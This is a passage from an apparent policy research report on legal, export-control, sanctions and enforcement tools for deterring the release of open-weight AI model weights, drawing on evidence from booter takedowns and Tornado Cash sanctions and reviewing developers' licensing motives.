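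New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, reports a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in May 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

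None of the three laws bans the release of a dangerous model. New York came closest with a bill that its legislature passed in June 2025. It would have banned deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban. California fines large developers for breaking their own frameworks. If a company's framework rules out publishing the weights of a model with certain hacking abilities, publishing them anyway could cost it up to $1 million. The fine doesn't apply if the company never made such a promise, and a company that did can revise its framework if it publishes its reasons.

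DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a thirtieth of the compute in California's threshold, so the law would not have covered it regardless of its developer's revenue. The state laws therefore apply mainly to large American companies that courts can already reach, and the penalties are sums these companies can easily afford. The laws' duties might also not survive a legal challenge. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that compulsory disclosure may violate developers' freedom of speech, with California as an early test case.

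There is no federal equivalent. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary 30-day review of models' hacking abilities before release and disclaimed any licensing. A Senate bill from September would go further, creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A single violation lasting a year could cost about $91 million.

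### China and the twenty "middle powers"

China has the strictest review before release. Every public-facing generative AI service needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can fine, suspend or blacklist the provider. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 filed models by the end of 2025. This regulator can reach the developers of the strongest open-weight models. However, the 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and model weights published for developers abroad are not clearly such a service.

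Most other governments have no frontier developer to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. Sixteen of the twenty address at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

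Governments have given almost none of the bodies that evaluate models in these jurisdictions the power to enforce anything, so an evaluator that discovers a dangerous ability in an open-weight model can usually only publish a warning or tell another agency. Schwab and colleagues found that the prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. A rule about use may help to convict a fraudster who used an open model, but the developer who published the model has not broken that rule.

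Weak laws in many countries would matter less if companies built every model to the strictest standard, as many did with their data systems under the EU's data protection law. Schwab and colleagues review a dispute about whether this will happen with AI. Some expect companies to sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra paperwork only for Europe. Others reply that the EU's code of practice calls for safety measures in the model itself, which would be costly to vary by market. An open-weight developer can't easily keep a version with weaker safeguards out of Europe, because anyone there can download it.

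### US export law and published weights

The Export Control Reform Act lets the US government stop a transfer before it happens. Cremean (2026) places the Act at the centre of the conflict between spreading American AI and keeping it from adversaries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through regulations. An exporter first works out whether the regulations cover an item. If they do, the exporter finds the item on a control list and checks whether its destination, recipient or intended use requires a licence. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

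The regulations do not apply to "published" technology or software, which is anything the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it on, for instance from a public website. Commerce has made a few exceptions to this rule, including for some encryption software and, since 2020, for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. It could presumably add one for model weights, but it has not done so.

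In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the control list for the first time, as item 4E091. The item covered weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but, as Gomes points out, excluded publicly released ones. It also excluded closed models less capable than the best open one, so each strong open release would have shrunk the set of controlled models. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

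Without an entry on the list, Commerce used a different power in June 2026. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that a particular transaction now needs a licence. On 12 June it sent one to Anthropic about two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, abroad or in the United States, could have access. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide.

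The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but covered nearly all foreigners. For foreigners in the United States, the order also depended on treating access to a model as a "release" of its technology. A customer who sends a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. The government's best reply is probably that a foreign lab can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by asking it enough questions and training a weaker model on the answers, which is called distillation. The essay finds this unpersuasive because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though experts can laboriously reconstruct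 source code from it.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that a customer sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls nearly three weeks after imposing them, once Anthropic had agreed to extra safeguards. Anthropic had complied long before any court could rule on the letter. A domestic company with much to lose may therefore obey an order it has a fair chance of defeating in court, so a threat against such a company may be stronger than its legal basis suggests.

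If Anthropic had instead published Fable 5's weights when it launched the model on 9 June, and had received the same letter three days later, it could not have disabled the copies. The regulations would also no longer have applied to the weights, because they would have been "published". *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints. An earlier article in Just Security argued that controls on open models themselves would be easy to evade and would reduce US influence.

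Commerce would have a stronger case if it acted before publication. Harvard Law Review accepts that handing over the weights, unlike answering a question, is probably a release of technology. A letter sent before the launch might therefore stop an American developer, although the developer could argue that publication takes the weights outside the regulations. Commerce would also have to learn about the model in time. And the regulations generally don't cover weights that a Chinese company trained in China. The day after the letter to Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open model and advertised that customers anywhere could download it. Z.ai must have trained it well before the letter, so the letter did not cause the release, but it gave Z.ai a selling point.

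The US government has mainly threatened foreign developers with other measures, including bans on government purchases and placement on the Entity List. This is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that can be supplied with controlled US items only under licence.

### Whether weights are speech

An American law against publishing weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts would have to decide whether the amendment covers weights. If it does, they would probably apply either intermediate or strict scrutiny. Intermediate scrutiny allows a law that restricts speech incidentally if the law serves an important purpose and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny requires the law to serve a compelling purpose and be narrowly drawn, and few laws pass it.

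The main precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged an export rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that his source code was expressive because cryptographers use such code to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion, and the case ended without a binding ruling. In *Junger* (2000) another appeals court held that source code in general deserves protection as speech. In *Corley* (2001) a third accepted that code for unlocking DVDs could be speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the law targeted what the code did.

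The most recent appellate ruling is less favourable to publishers. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes designs for 3D-printed guns, challenged a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to distribute such files to residents who are not licensed or registered manufacturers. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and nearby states, upheld the dismissal of the case. It held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone seeking protection must show that their particular use of the code communicates ideas. Courts should consider the type of code, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. Defense Distributed had not provided these details for its files. In August the company asked the Supreme Court to review the case (Josh C, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*). In September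 the Court told the state to respond, which does not mean that it will hear the case (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

Weights are harder to read than any of this code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they work as instructions to a machine, and that even a skilled engineer can't learn what a model does by looking at billions of numbers. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who posts weights to protest regulation. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a chatbot can produce an opinion that neither its user nor anyone at the company holds, which makes it hard to call that opinion a message from one person to another.

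In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) takes the opposite view. He distinguishes the algorithms that run a language model, which are instructions, from the weights, which he regards as data representing a body of human writing. People choose that writing, and the Supreme Court protects the editorial judgement behind a compilation of other people's speech. Their choices affect the model's output, so a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. He also rejects the idea that speech must be readable in its raw form, since nobody can read the etchings on a CD-ROM.

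The Third Circuit's approach seems to favour Rozenshtein in the typical case, where a company posts weights so that customers can run them. A laboratory that publishes weights for researchers who study how models work internally would have a better claim to speech protection. Paradis's argument is strongest against a government that objects to a model's views, as in his Fox News example. A law covering only models with a measured ability to break into computers, by contrast, would target function, much like the law in *Corley*, and could well survive even if weights were speech.

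Restrictions that apply before release are also hard to defend, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. Even if it does protect weights, they expect courts to permit a licensing system with proper procedural safeguards, though they say Congress would have to pass a new law first. They think courts would be much less likely to let the government classify AI research as secret, because it would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system because it is unclear whether weights are speech.

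The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot could not easily challenge a US ban in its own name. American users might challenge it instead, because an earlier ruling recognised a right to receive publications from abroad.

### The exemption for informational materials

A similar argument applies to economic sanctions. Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block transactions with foreign parties during a declared emergency. A 1988 amendment bars the president from using this power to restrict trade in "informational materials", directly or indirectly. Congress widened this exemption in 1994 to cover materials in any format, and the statute's examples include publications, films, artworks and CD-ROMs.

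If weights are informational materials, the president could not use this statute to stop Americans from downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro. The exemption's words "any format" and its mention of CD-ROMs, which only a machine can read, favour treating weights as informational materials. In 2020 two federal judges applied the exemption to TikTok, blocking emergency orders against the app because users shared videos and other information through it. The company that sued over the June 2026 letter also relied on the exemption, and Harvard Law Review calls it arguable that a model and its outputs qualify.

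The argument against applying the exemption to weights is that every example it lists is something people read, watch or hear, while people run weights to get work done. The Treasury Department, which administers most sanctions, has long excluded software subject to the export regulations from the exemption. Published weights are not subject to those regulations, so this exclusion may not cover them. No appeals court has settled whether the exemption covers weights. The Tornado Cash litigation, the best-known dispute over sanctions on code, was decided on the meaning of "property".

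Even under a broad exemption, the government could probably still freeze a developer's American bank accounts or prohibit paid consulting for the developer, since neither measure directly restricts the files. The exemption applies only to this statute, so it doesn't limit controls under the Export Control Reform Act.

### Collecting a penalty across a border

A law can cover a foreign company without giving the regulator any means of collecting penalties from it. Italy's dealings with DeepSeek show both what regulators can achieve and the limits of their power. On 28 January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked two DeepSeek companies what personal data they collected. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's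 and Google's Italian stores.

The order concerned users' data and did not forbid the model. Anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek-R1's weights and run them locally, so the regulator had no comparable control over the open release.

DeepSeek was more cooperative in a later Italian case. In June 2025 the competition authority opened an investigation into whether the company adequately warned users that its chatbot could make things up. DeepSeek offered clearer warnings, and the authority made them binding and closed the case around the turn of the year. The changes took little effort, and DeepSeek presumably wanted to keep its Italian users.

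Fines may go uncollected when a company has no business or assets to lose in the regulating country, as the case of Clearview AI shows. Clearview is an American firm that collected billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition service for police. Between 2022 and 2024, the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million. France added €5.2 million when the company ignored its order, bringing the EU total to €95.7 million. Britain also fined Clearview £7.5 million, which the company has fought in the courts. Clearview said it had no office or customers in the EU and called the Dutch fine unenforceable. By October 2025, when the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, no authority had reported collecting any of the €95.7 million.

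Clearview did have to compensate people in the United States for the same conduct. People whose faces were in its database sued under an Illinois law on biometric data and other state laws, and a federal judge approved a settlement in March 2025. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so it gave the claimants a claim to 23% of the company, worth about $52 million at the time. Clearview was close to judgment-proof in Shavell's sense even in an American court, but the claimants there could at least get a stake in the company.

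European regulators would struggle to collect their fines through American courts. Most US states have adopted a uniform law on recognising foreign money judgments, and it excludes fines and other penalties. The 2019 Hague convention on judgments doesn't help either, because it covers civil and commercial cases but not administrative ones. Compensation awards are easier to enforce abroad. American courts often recognise foreign judgments that compensate an injured person, and Chinese courts have enforced several American commercial judgments on the basis of reciprocity. For a foreign lab with no local assets, a private lawsuit over actual harm may therefore be a more credible threat than a regulator's much larger fine.

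Chinese law can also make it harder to gather evidence. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval, which may conflict with an EU request for technical documents. Criminal charges are also hard to enforce, because China does not extradite its own citizens. They still have some deterrent effect on executives who travel abroad, since a third country might arrest and extradite them.

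### Sovereign immunity

A state has legal protection that companies lack. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, American courts cannot hear most civil cases against foreign states. The most relevant exception is for commercial activity. A government that sold access to a model might fall under it, but one that gave weights away as a public service would have a stronger claim to immunity. China's immunity law, in force since 2024, has a similar commercial exception.

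Winning such a case doesn't guarantee payment, because separate rules protect a foreign state's property. In March 2025 a federal judge ordered China, which had refused to take part in the case, to pay the state of Missouri more than $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Missouri then had to look for Chinese property that it could lawfully seize, which excludes embassies and most central bank reserves.

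Few open-weight developers could claim this immunity. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that ownership makes a company part of a foreign state only if the state directly holds most of its shares. The small "golden shares" that Graylin and Rosenwasser say Beijing holds in leading AI companies would not be enough. A privately owned lab that publishes with a government's encouragement can therefore be sued in the United States, but that government is probably immune.

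## Experiments and natural experiments on anonymous online offenders

Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of penalties for publishing model weights, and there is little enforcement to study because almost no law forbids publication. The closest evidence concerns people who do other forbidden things online, usually anonymously. Researchers have run randomised trials on people who break into computers. They have also compared behaviour before and after police acted against services that attack websites for a fee, and before and after the US Treasury blacklisted a program for hiding cryptocurrency payments. Other causes are harder to rule out in these comparisons than in the randomised trials.

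### Warning banners on decoy computers

Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up decoy computers and waited for intruders to break in. Some decoys then displayed a warning banner and the rest displayed nothing. The first of two experiments used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions. The second used 502 and recorded 3,768.

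The banner made intrusions significantly shorter, but it did not reduce their number or make intruders leave immediately. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that offenders limit an offence without giving it up. The banner shortened repeat visits less on computers with high bandwidth, which are presumably worth more to an attacker.

Later trials examined what intruders did once inside. *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) tested a message about surveillance and found that it made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits. In 2017, Alexander Testa and colleagues tested a banner about the possible consequences of intrusion. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, it had no statistically significant effect on whether intruders explored the system or changed file permissions.

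The intruders had little reason to think anyone would trace them, so these trials tested the wording of a threat more than its enforcement. A small effect is unsurprising given Nagin's evidence that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. It still helps a computer's owner, since an intruder who leaves early may do less damage. It would help much less against someone uploading a model, because a hurried upload delivers the same files.

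### Attacks for hire

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks by subscription, typically for $10 to $20 a month. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions customers who knock opponents out of online games and teenagers who disrupt school exams. Many customers wrongly believe that using a booter is legal.

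In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) measured the effects of police action with two datasets. The first came from decoy servers and covered five years from 2014. Booters often send small requests to badly configured servers while forging the victim's address as the sender, so the servers flood the victim with much larger replies. Decoys that imitate these servers can therefore log the victims. The second dataset was the running totals of attacks that booters advertise on their own websites. The researchers estimated how many attacks to expect each week from the long-term trend and the time of year, then checked whether the actual number fell below this after each intervention. Vu and colleagues used the same method on later takedowns, with four sources of attack data.

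| Intervention | Change in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Highly publicised court cases | No consistent effect | – |
| Takedown of a single booter | Significant fall | Short-lived |
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | Significant fall worldwide | 13 weeks |
| British police buy search adverts, December 2017 to June 2018 | Attacks on UK targets stop growing while others rise | About six months |
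| FBI seizes 15 domains, with three arrests, December 2018 | Down by a third | At least 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 domains, with seven arrests, December 2022 | Down 20–40% | About six weeks |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

The court cases had no consistent effect, even though some sentences were substantial. In 2017 a British court gave a 19-year-old 24 months, later cut to 21, for running a booter that customers had reportedly used for 1.7 million attacks. Attacks did fall after HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised. The forum's owner closed it after a phone conversation with an FBI agent, and the FBI did not need to prosecute. A week before the closure, a huge attack had cut off Twitter and Netflix, using a program whose source code first appeared on the forum.

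The British adverts were also cheap, costing a few thousand pounds. They told people who searched Google for booters that the attacks were illegal. The effect vanished soon after the adverts stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. Adverts might also deter some model releases if a law forbade those releases and hobbyists didn't know about it. They would do little to deter people who already know the law.

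The December 2022 operation took about half of all working booters offline. Of the 48 booters affected, 25 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. The new sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, but the total number of attacks still recovered. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, had escaped both rounds of seizures, and new small booters opened. Attacks tend to dip around Christmas, so Vu and colleagues suggest treating the measured fall as an upper limit on the operation's effect. All 11 booters that police targeted in May 2023 returned.

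The police had more success changing opinions. Forum users became less likely to claim that booters were legal, and more talked about arrest. British police also ran fake booters that displayed a warning to anyone who registered. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that the fear of accidentally signing up with the police can become a powerful deterrent. Police could similarly post decoy model files to unsettle downloaders, though a publisher could counter this with a checksum, a short code people can use to verify that their copy matches the original.

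These results look optimistic as a guide to published weights, because a booter's operator has to keep servers running and someone who has published weights does not. In slides about their study, Collier and colleagues call it unusual for interventions to work, and describe managing a booter's servers as tedious, low-status work. An operator who loses a domain has to do more of that work or quit, and 23 of the 48 booters never came back.

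Booter customers also make little effort to hide. Fewer than 3% of visits to seized sites came through a public proxy, which conceals a visitor's IP address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. Police could have identified many of these people but chose mainly to pursue the operators, partly because they believed most customers were minors. Someone leaking a stolen frontier model would probably take more care to hide their identity.

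### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is the nearest parallel to published weights, because nobody could take it down, not even its developers. It is a mixer, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Most people used it on Ethereum, a public ledger where anyone can trace payments between addresses. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ETH (Ethereum's currency), into a pool of identical deposits and keeps a secret code. Later the user proves they know one of the pool's codes, without revealing which one, and withdraws the money to a new address. If the pool holds 1,000 people's deposits, an observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing who made a given withdrawal. In 2020 the developers gave up the power to change the program, and it will run for as long as Ethereum does.

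On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash, alleging that people had laundered more than $7 billion through it. The alleged total included at least $455 million stolen on behalf of North Korea, according to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*. The sanctions barred Americans from using the mixer, but the program itself worked as before.

Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) tracked the use of Tornado Cash on Ethereum from January 2020 to December 2023 in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. After the sanctions, average weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. Total transactions fell by 72% and stayed low until the data ended nearly 17 months later. The number of new addresses making deposits fell from about 297 a week to 70.

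Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, report a steeper fall of more than 90% within a month on Ethereum and two other blockchains. This probably overstates the lasting effect on Ethereum. They report an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions, but by their own count Tornado Cash received only about 202,000 Ethereum deposits between its launch and June 2025. At 3,800 a week, it would have reached that total in about a year.

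The two studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that people withdrew a lot at first, but balances later rose above their earlier average in every Ethereum pool except the one for 100 ETH deposits. Cristodaro and colleagues say that the Ethereum pools, which had held more than 200,000 ETH, lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. Yet subtracting their withdrawal count from their deposit count leaves about 148,000 ETH in June 2025. Brownworth and colleagues' account therefore seems more accurate, and it suggests that the mixer remained usable for those willing to use it.

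It is unclear how many of the people who left were criminals. Blockchain data don't show users' nationalities, so some of those who stayed may have been foreigners whom the sanctions didn't bind. Cristodaro and colleagues also had no unsanctioned mixer for comparison and could not see whether users had moved to other services. Total money laundering may have fallen by much less than 72%, or not at all.

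### How intermediaries responded

Gatekeepers probably caused much of the fall in Tornado Cash's use. Its main websites went offline, some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked payments linked to it, and major wallet apps disabled access or displayed warnings. Users could still send instructions directly to the program, but this took more skill.

Every transaction also had to get onto the ledger. Firms called builders assemble transactions into blocks, and participants called proposers choose which block to add next. If all the builders had refused Tornado Cash transactions, or all the proposers had rejected blocks containing them, the mixer would have stopped working. For the first year, most large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions. Six Ethereum users had challenged the sanctions in court, and it wasn't clear whether adding someone else's transaction to a block broke the law.

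On 17 August 2023 a federal court in Texas upheld the sanctions on Tornado Cash. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had begun leaving out its transactions. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that legal clarity was a key factor in whether builders cooperated. The ruling gave builders more reason to think the penalty applied to them, though the penalty itself had not changed.

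The mixer kept running anyway. From then until early December, Titan Builder, which had built about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks, processed nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that large builders handled. The two largest proposers, with 40% of blocks between them, accepted blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions throughout. Those blocks earned up to 23% less in fees than others, so Brownworth and colleagues attribute the refusal to cooperate to principle rather than money. A publisher who believes in openness on principle might need only one willing host, just as Tornado Cash needed only one willing builder.

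### The appeal and the prosecutions

In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the Texas ruling. The sanctions statute lets the president block foreign "property", and the judges held that a program that nobody can own, alter or keep others from using is not property. Model weights usually have an owner who licenses them, so a developer might not be able to use the same argument.

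The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025 (Stone 2026, *Is Tornado Cash Legal in the US Now?*). Cristodaro and colleagues found that use had not substantially recovered by June, which they attribute to lasting damage to users' confidence. That is plausible, but three months is a short time, and American prosecutors were still pursuing one of the founders.

That founder, Roman Storm, went on trial in New York in July 2025. The jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Stone reports that a retrial on those two charges is due to begin on 26 April 2027. In 2024, a Dutch court sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months for money laundering.

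Storm and Pertsev had worked under their own names in countries that could arrest them, as most employees of Western AI labs do. Prosecuting them could not remove the software, but it may have deterred other programmers. Neither study tried to measure that effect. The figures for Tornado Cash show how people responded to a threat against using existing software, so they are better evidence about a ban on downloading or hosting a published model than about a penalty for publishing one.

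Even as evidence about users, the figures probably overstate what a ban on a model could achieve. A mixer hides each user among the others, so it becomes less useful as people leave, and the sanctions drove away some users, which encouraged others to follow. A language model on someone's own computer works just as well if everyone else deletes their copy. Wide use brings some benefits, such as better tools and customised versions, but a fraudster can usually manage without them.

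### From repeated offences to a single upload

Booter attacks and mixer transactions are frequent, and most do limited harm on their own. If police prevent a third of the attacks, they spare roughly a third of the victims, even if no offender quits for good. Some uploads of model weights are similar. Many of the people who post models with the safeguards removed are probably hobbyists who would stop if a host closed their account or the police sent them a letter. The results for HackForums and the search adverts are most relevant to these hobbyists, although the effects would probably fade within months unless the pressure continued.

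The first release of a stolen or newly dangerous model is different because it only has to happen once. Few people could make such a release, which helps investigators, but those few may have stronger motives than a teenager who wants to win a game. A thief might want money, and an employee might leak a model out of conviction.

Tornado Cash transactions fell by 72%. Even if a threat had a 72% chance of deterring each potential uploader, which is a generous assumption, the chance of at least one upload would be about 63% with three people deciding independently and 96% with ten.

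## Observed behaviour of open releasers and hosting sites

A company that spends heavily on training a model and then gives the weights away usually expects something in return. A threatened penalty has to outweigh that gain, which is Becker's *Y*.

### What developers gain from open weights

Alibaba, the Chinese retail and computing group, gives away its Qwen models partly to win customers for its cloud business. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) calls Qwen a funnel into Alibaba Cloud, whose AI revenue helps justify roughly $17 billion a year of spending on new infrastructure. Companies can run Qwen anywhere, but Alibaba's own cloud is a convenient place to do so. Alibaba also sells direct access to its models, charging overseas customers $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-Max, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang,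 2026).

Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when many organisations run models themselves, whether or not anyone pays for the model. It publishes its own open-weight models, called Nemotron, and Sharma reports that it is pursuing deals with governments for national AI systems, which other American firms won't do. A similar motive may exist in China. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers were running its spring 2026 model on their hardware the day it came out. But DeepSeek doesn't sell chips, so the benefit goes mainly to the chipmakers and to a government that wants them to succeed.

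Openness brought Moonshot attention. Its first Kimi model was closed and did so badly that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected, a blog on technology and geopolitics. In July 2026 Kimi K3 reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Moonshot is preparing to go public, and fame presumably helps with investors, though it is hard to separate from the quality of the model. Alibaba's reach is larger. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reports more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Automated systems download the same files repeatedly, so these figures better indicate how widely developers rely on a model than how many people use it.

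Most of the evidence on recruitment comes from founders' own statements. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, and that openness earns a company respect.

Publishing weights also lets other companies serve customers the developer can't serve. Moonshot stopped accepting new sign-ups after launching K3 on 16 July because it was short of computing power. It released the weights on 27 July, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers already selling access that day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Most charged the same price as Moonshot.

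Cheap open models put pressure on the prices of closed ones, but it is less clear that developers publish for this reason. In *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with xAI's closed model Grok 4.6. In mid-August, a million output tokens cost about $0.87 from DeepSeek and $6 from xAI. Four days after the article appeared, DeepSeek's peak price was due to rise from 6 yuan to 27, or about $3.90, so xAI would then charge only about one and a half times as much. 吕 attributes falling prices for closed models mainly to a price war among companies such as OpenAI and Google.

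Some developers say they publish out of conviction. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an August 2026 essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI (Fortune, 2026). But the essay also presented American open models as a way to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot, and Meta still keeps its strongest model closed, so conviction is at most part of the reason Meta publishes models. It explains more of the Swiss public consortium's decision to publish, since the consortium has no cloud business to promote.

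### How licences recover revenue

The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page lets anyone use, change and sell the model for free, with extra conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to a company that uses the model only internally, or that buys access from Moonshot or one of its certified partners. The licence for Kimi K2, a year earlier, had only the display requirement.

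The $20 million limit counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from Kimi, so almost every cloud that resells models exceeds it. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of what the three American companies earned from K3. The talks were at an early stage in August. Moonshot's revenue from selling access directly has reportedly tripled since K3 came out, so free weights do not seem to have ruined that business.

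A licence is also a kind of threat, because Moonshot could sue a company that broke it. The hosting clause applies to companies that Moonshot can easily find, since cloud providers have to advertise the models they sell. Moonshot would struggle to detect a bank running K3 on its own servers, and the licence doesn't charge the bank anything.

Contracts with American clouds also make Moonshot easier for Washington to threaten. Interconnected argues that US authorities would have struggled to ban a cloud from downloading the weights, but that a contract with Moonshot is clearly a transaction they could block. Moonshot would then lose revenue and convenient distribution, though the weights would still be public.

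American developers restrict large users too. Meta's licence for its earlier Llama models required companies with more than 700 million monthly users, in practice its biggest rivals, to ask for permission. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a new licence with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

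### Moves towards and away from openness

Meta has changed course twice. It was the best-known open-weight developer until Llama 4 had a lukewarm reception in 2025 and closed models pulled ahead. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. It then published Muse Glimmer, a small model for laptops, on 10 August and the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open in October. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treats this as a reversal, but it is only partial because the stronger Muse Wonder remains closed.

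| Developer | Change in 2025–2026 | Likely commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Closed its new flagship, then opened two Muse models | Weak reception of Llama 4, then competition from Chinese open models |
| Alibaba | Opened a top-tier "Max" model for the first time in August 2026 | Cloud customers, and reportedly a share of large users' revenue |
| Moonshot | Kept publishing weights but added the hosting clause in July 2026 | Training costs and a planned share listing |
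| OpenAI | Published gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since 2019 | Competition from other open models |
| xAI | Published older Grok models but kept Grok 4.6 closed | Sales of its newest models |
| Amazon | Published Ergo in December 2026 | Customers who wanted to run and train it themselves |

The law may have influenced Meta somewhat. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, argues that the EU AI Act's open-source exemption rewards this approach. An earlier article, Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that the exemption does not extend to frontier models. A company therefore saves some paperwork by opening a weaker model and gains much less by opening its best one.

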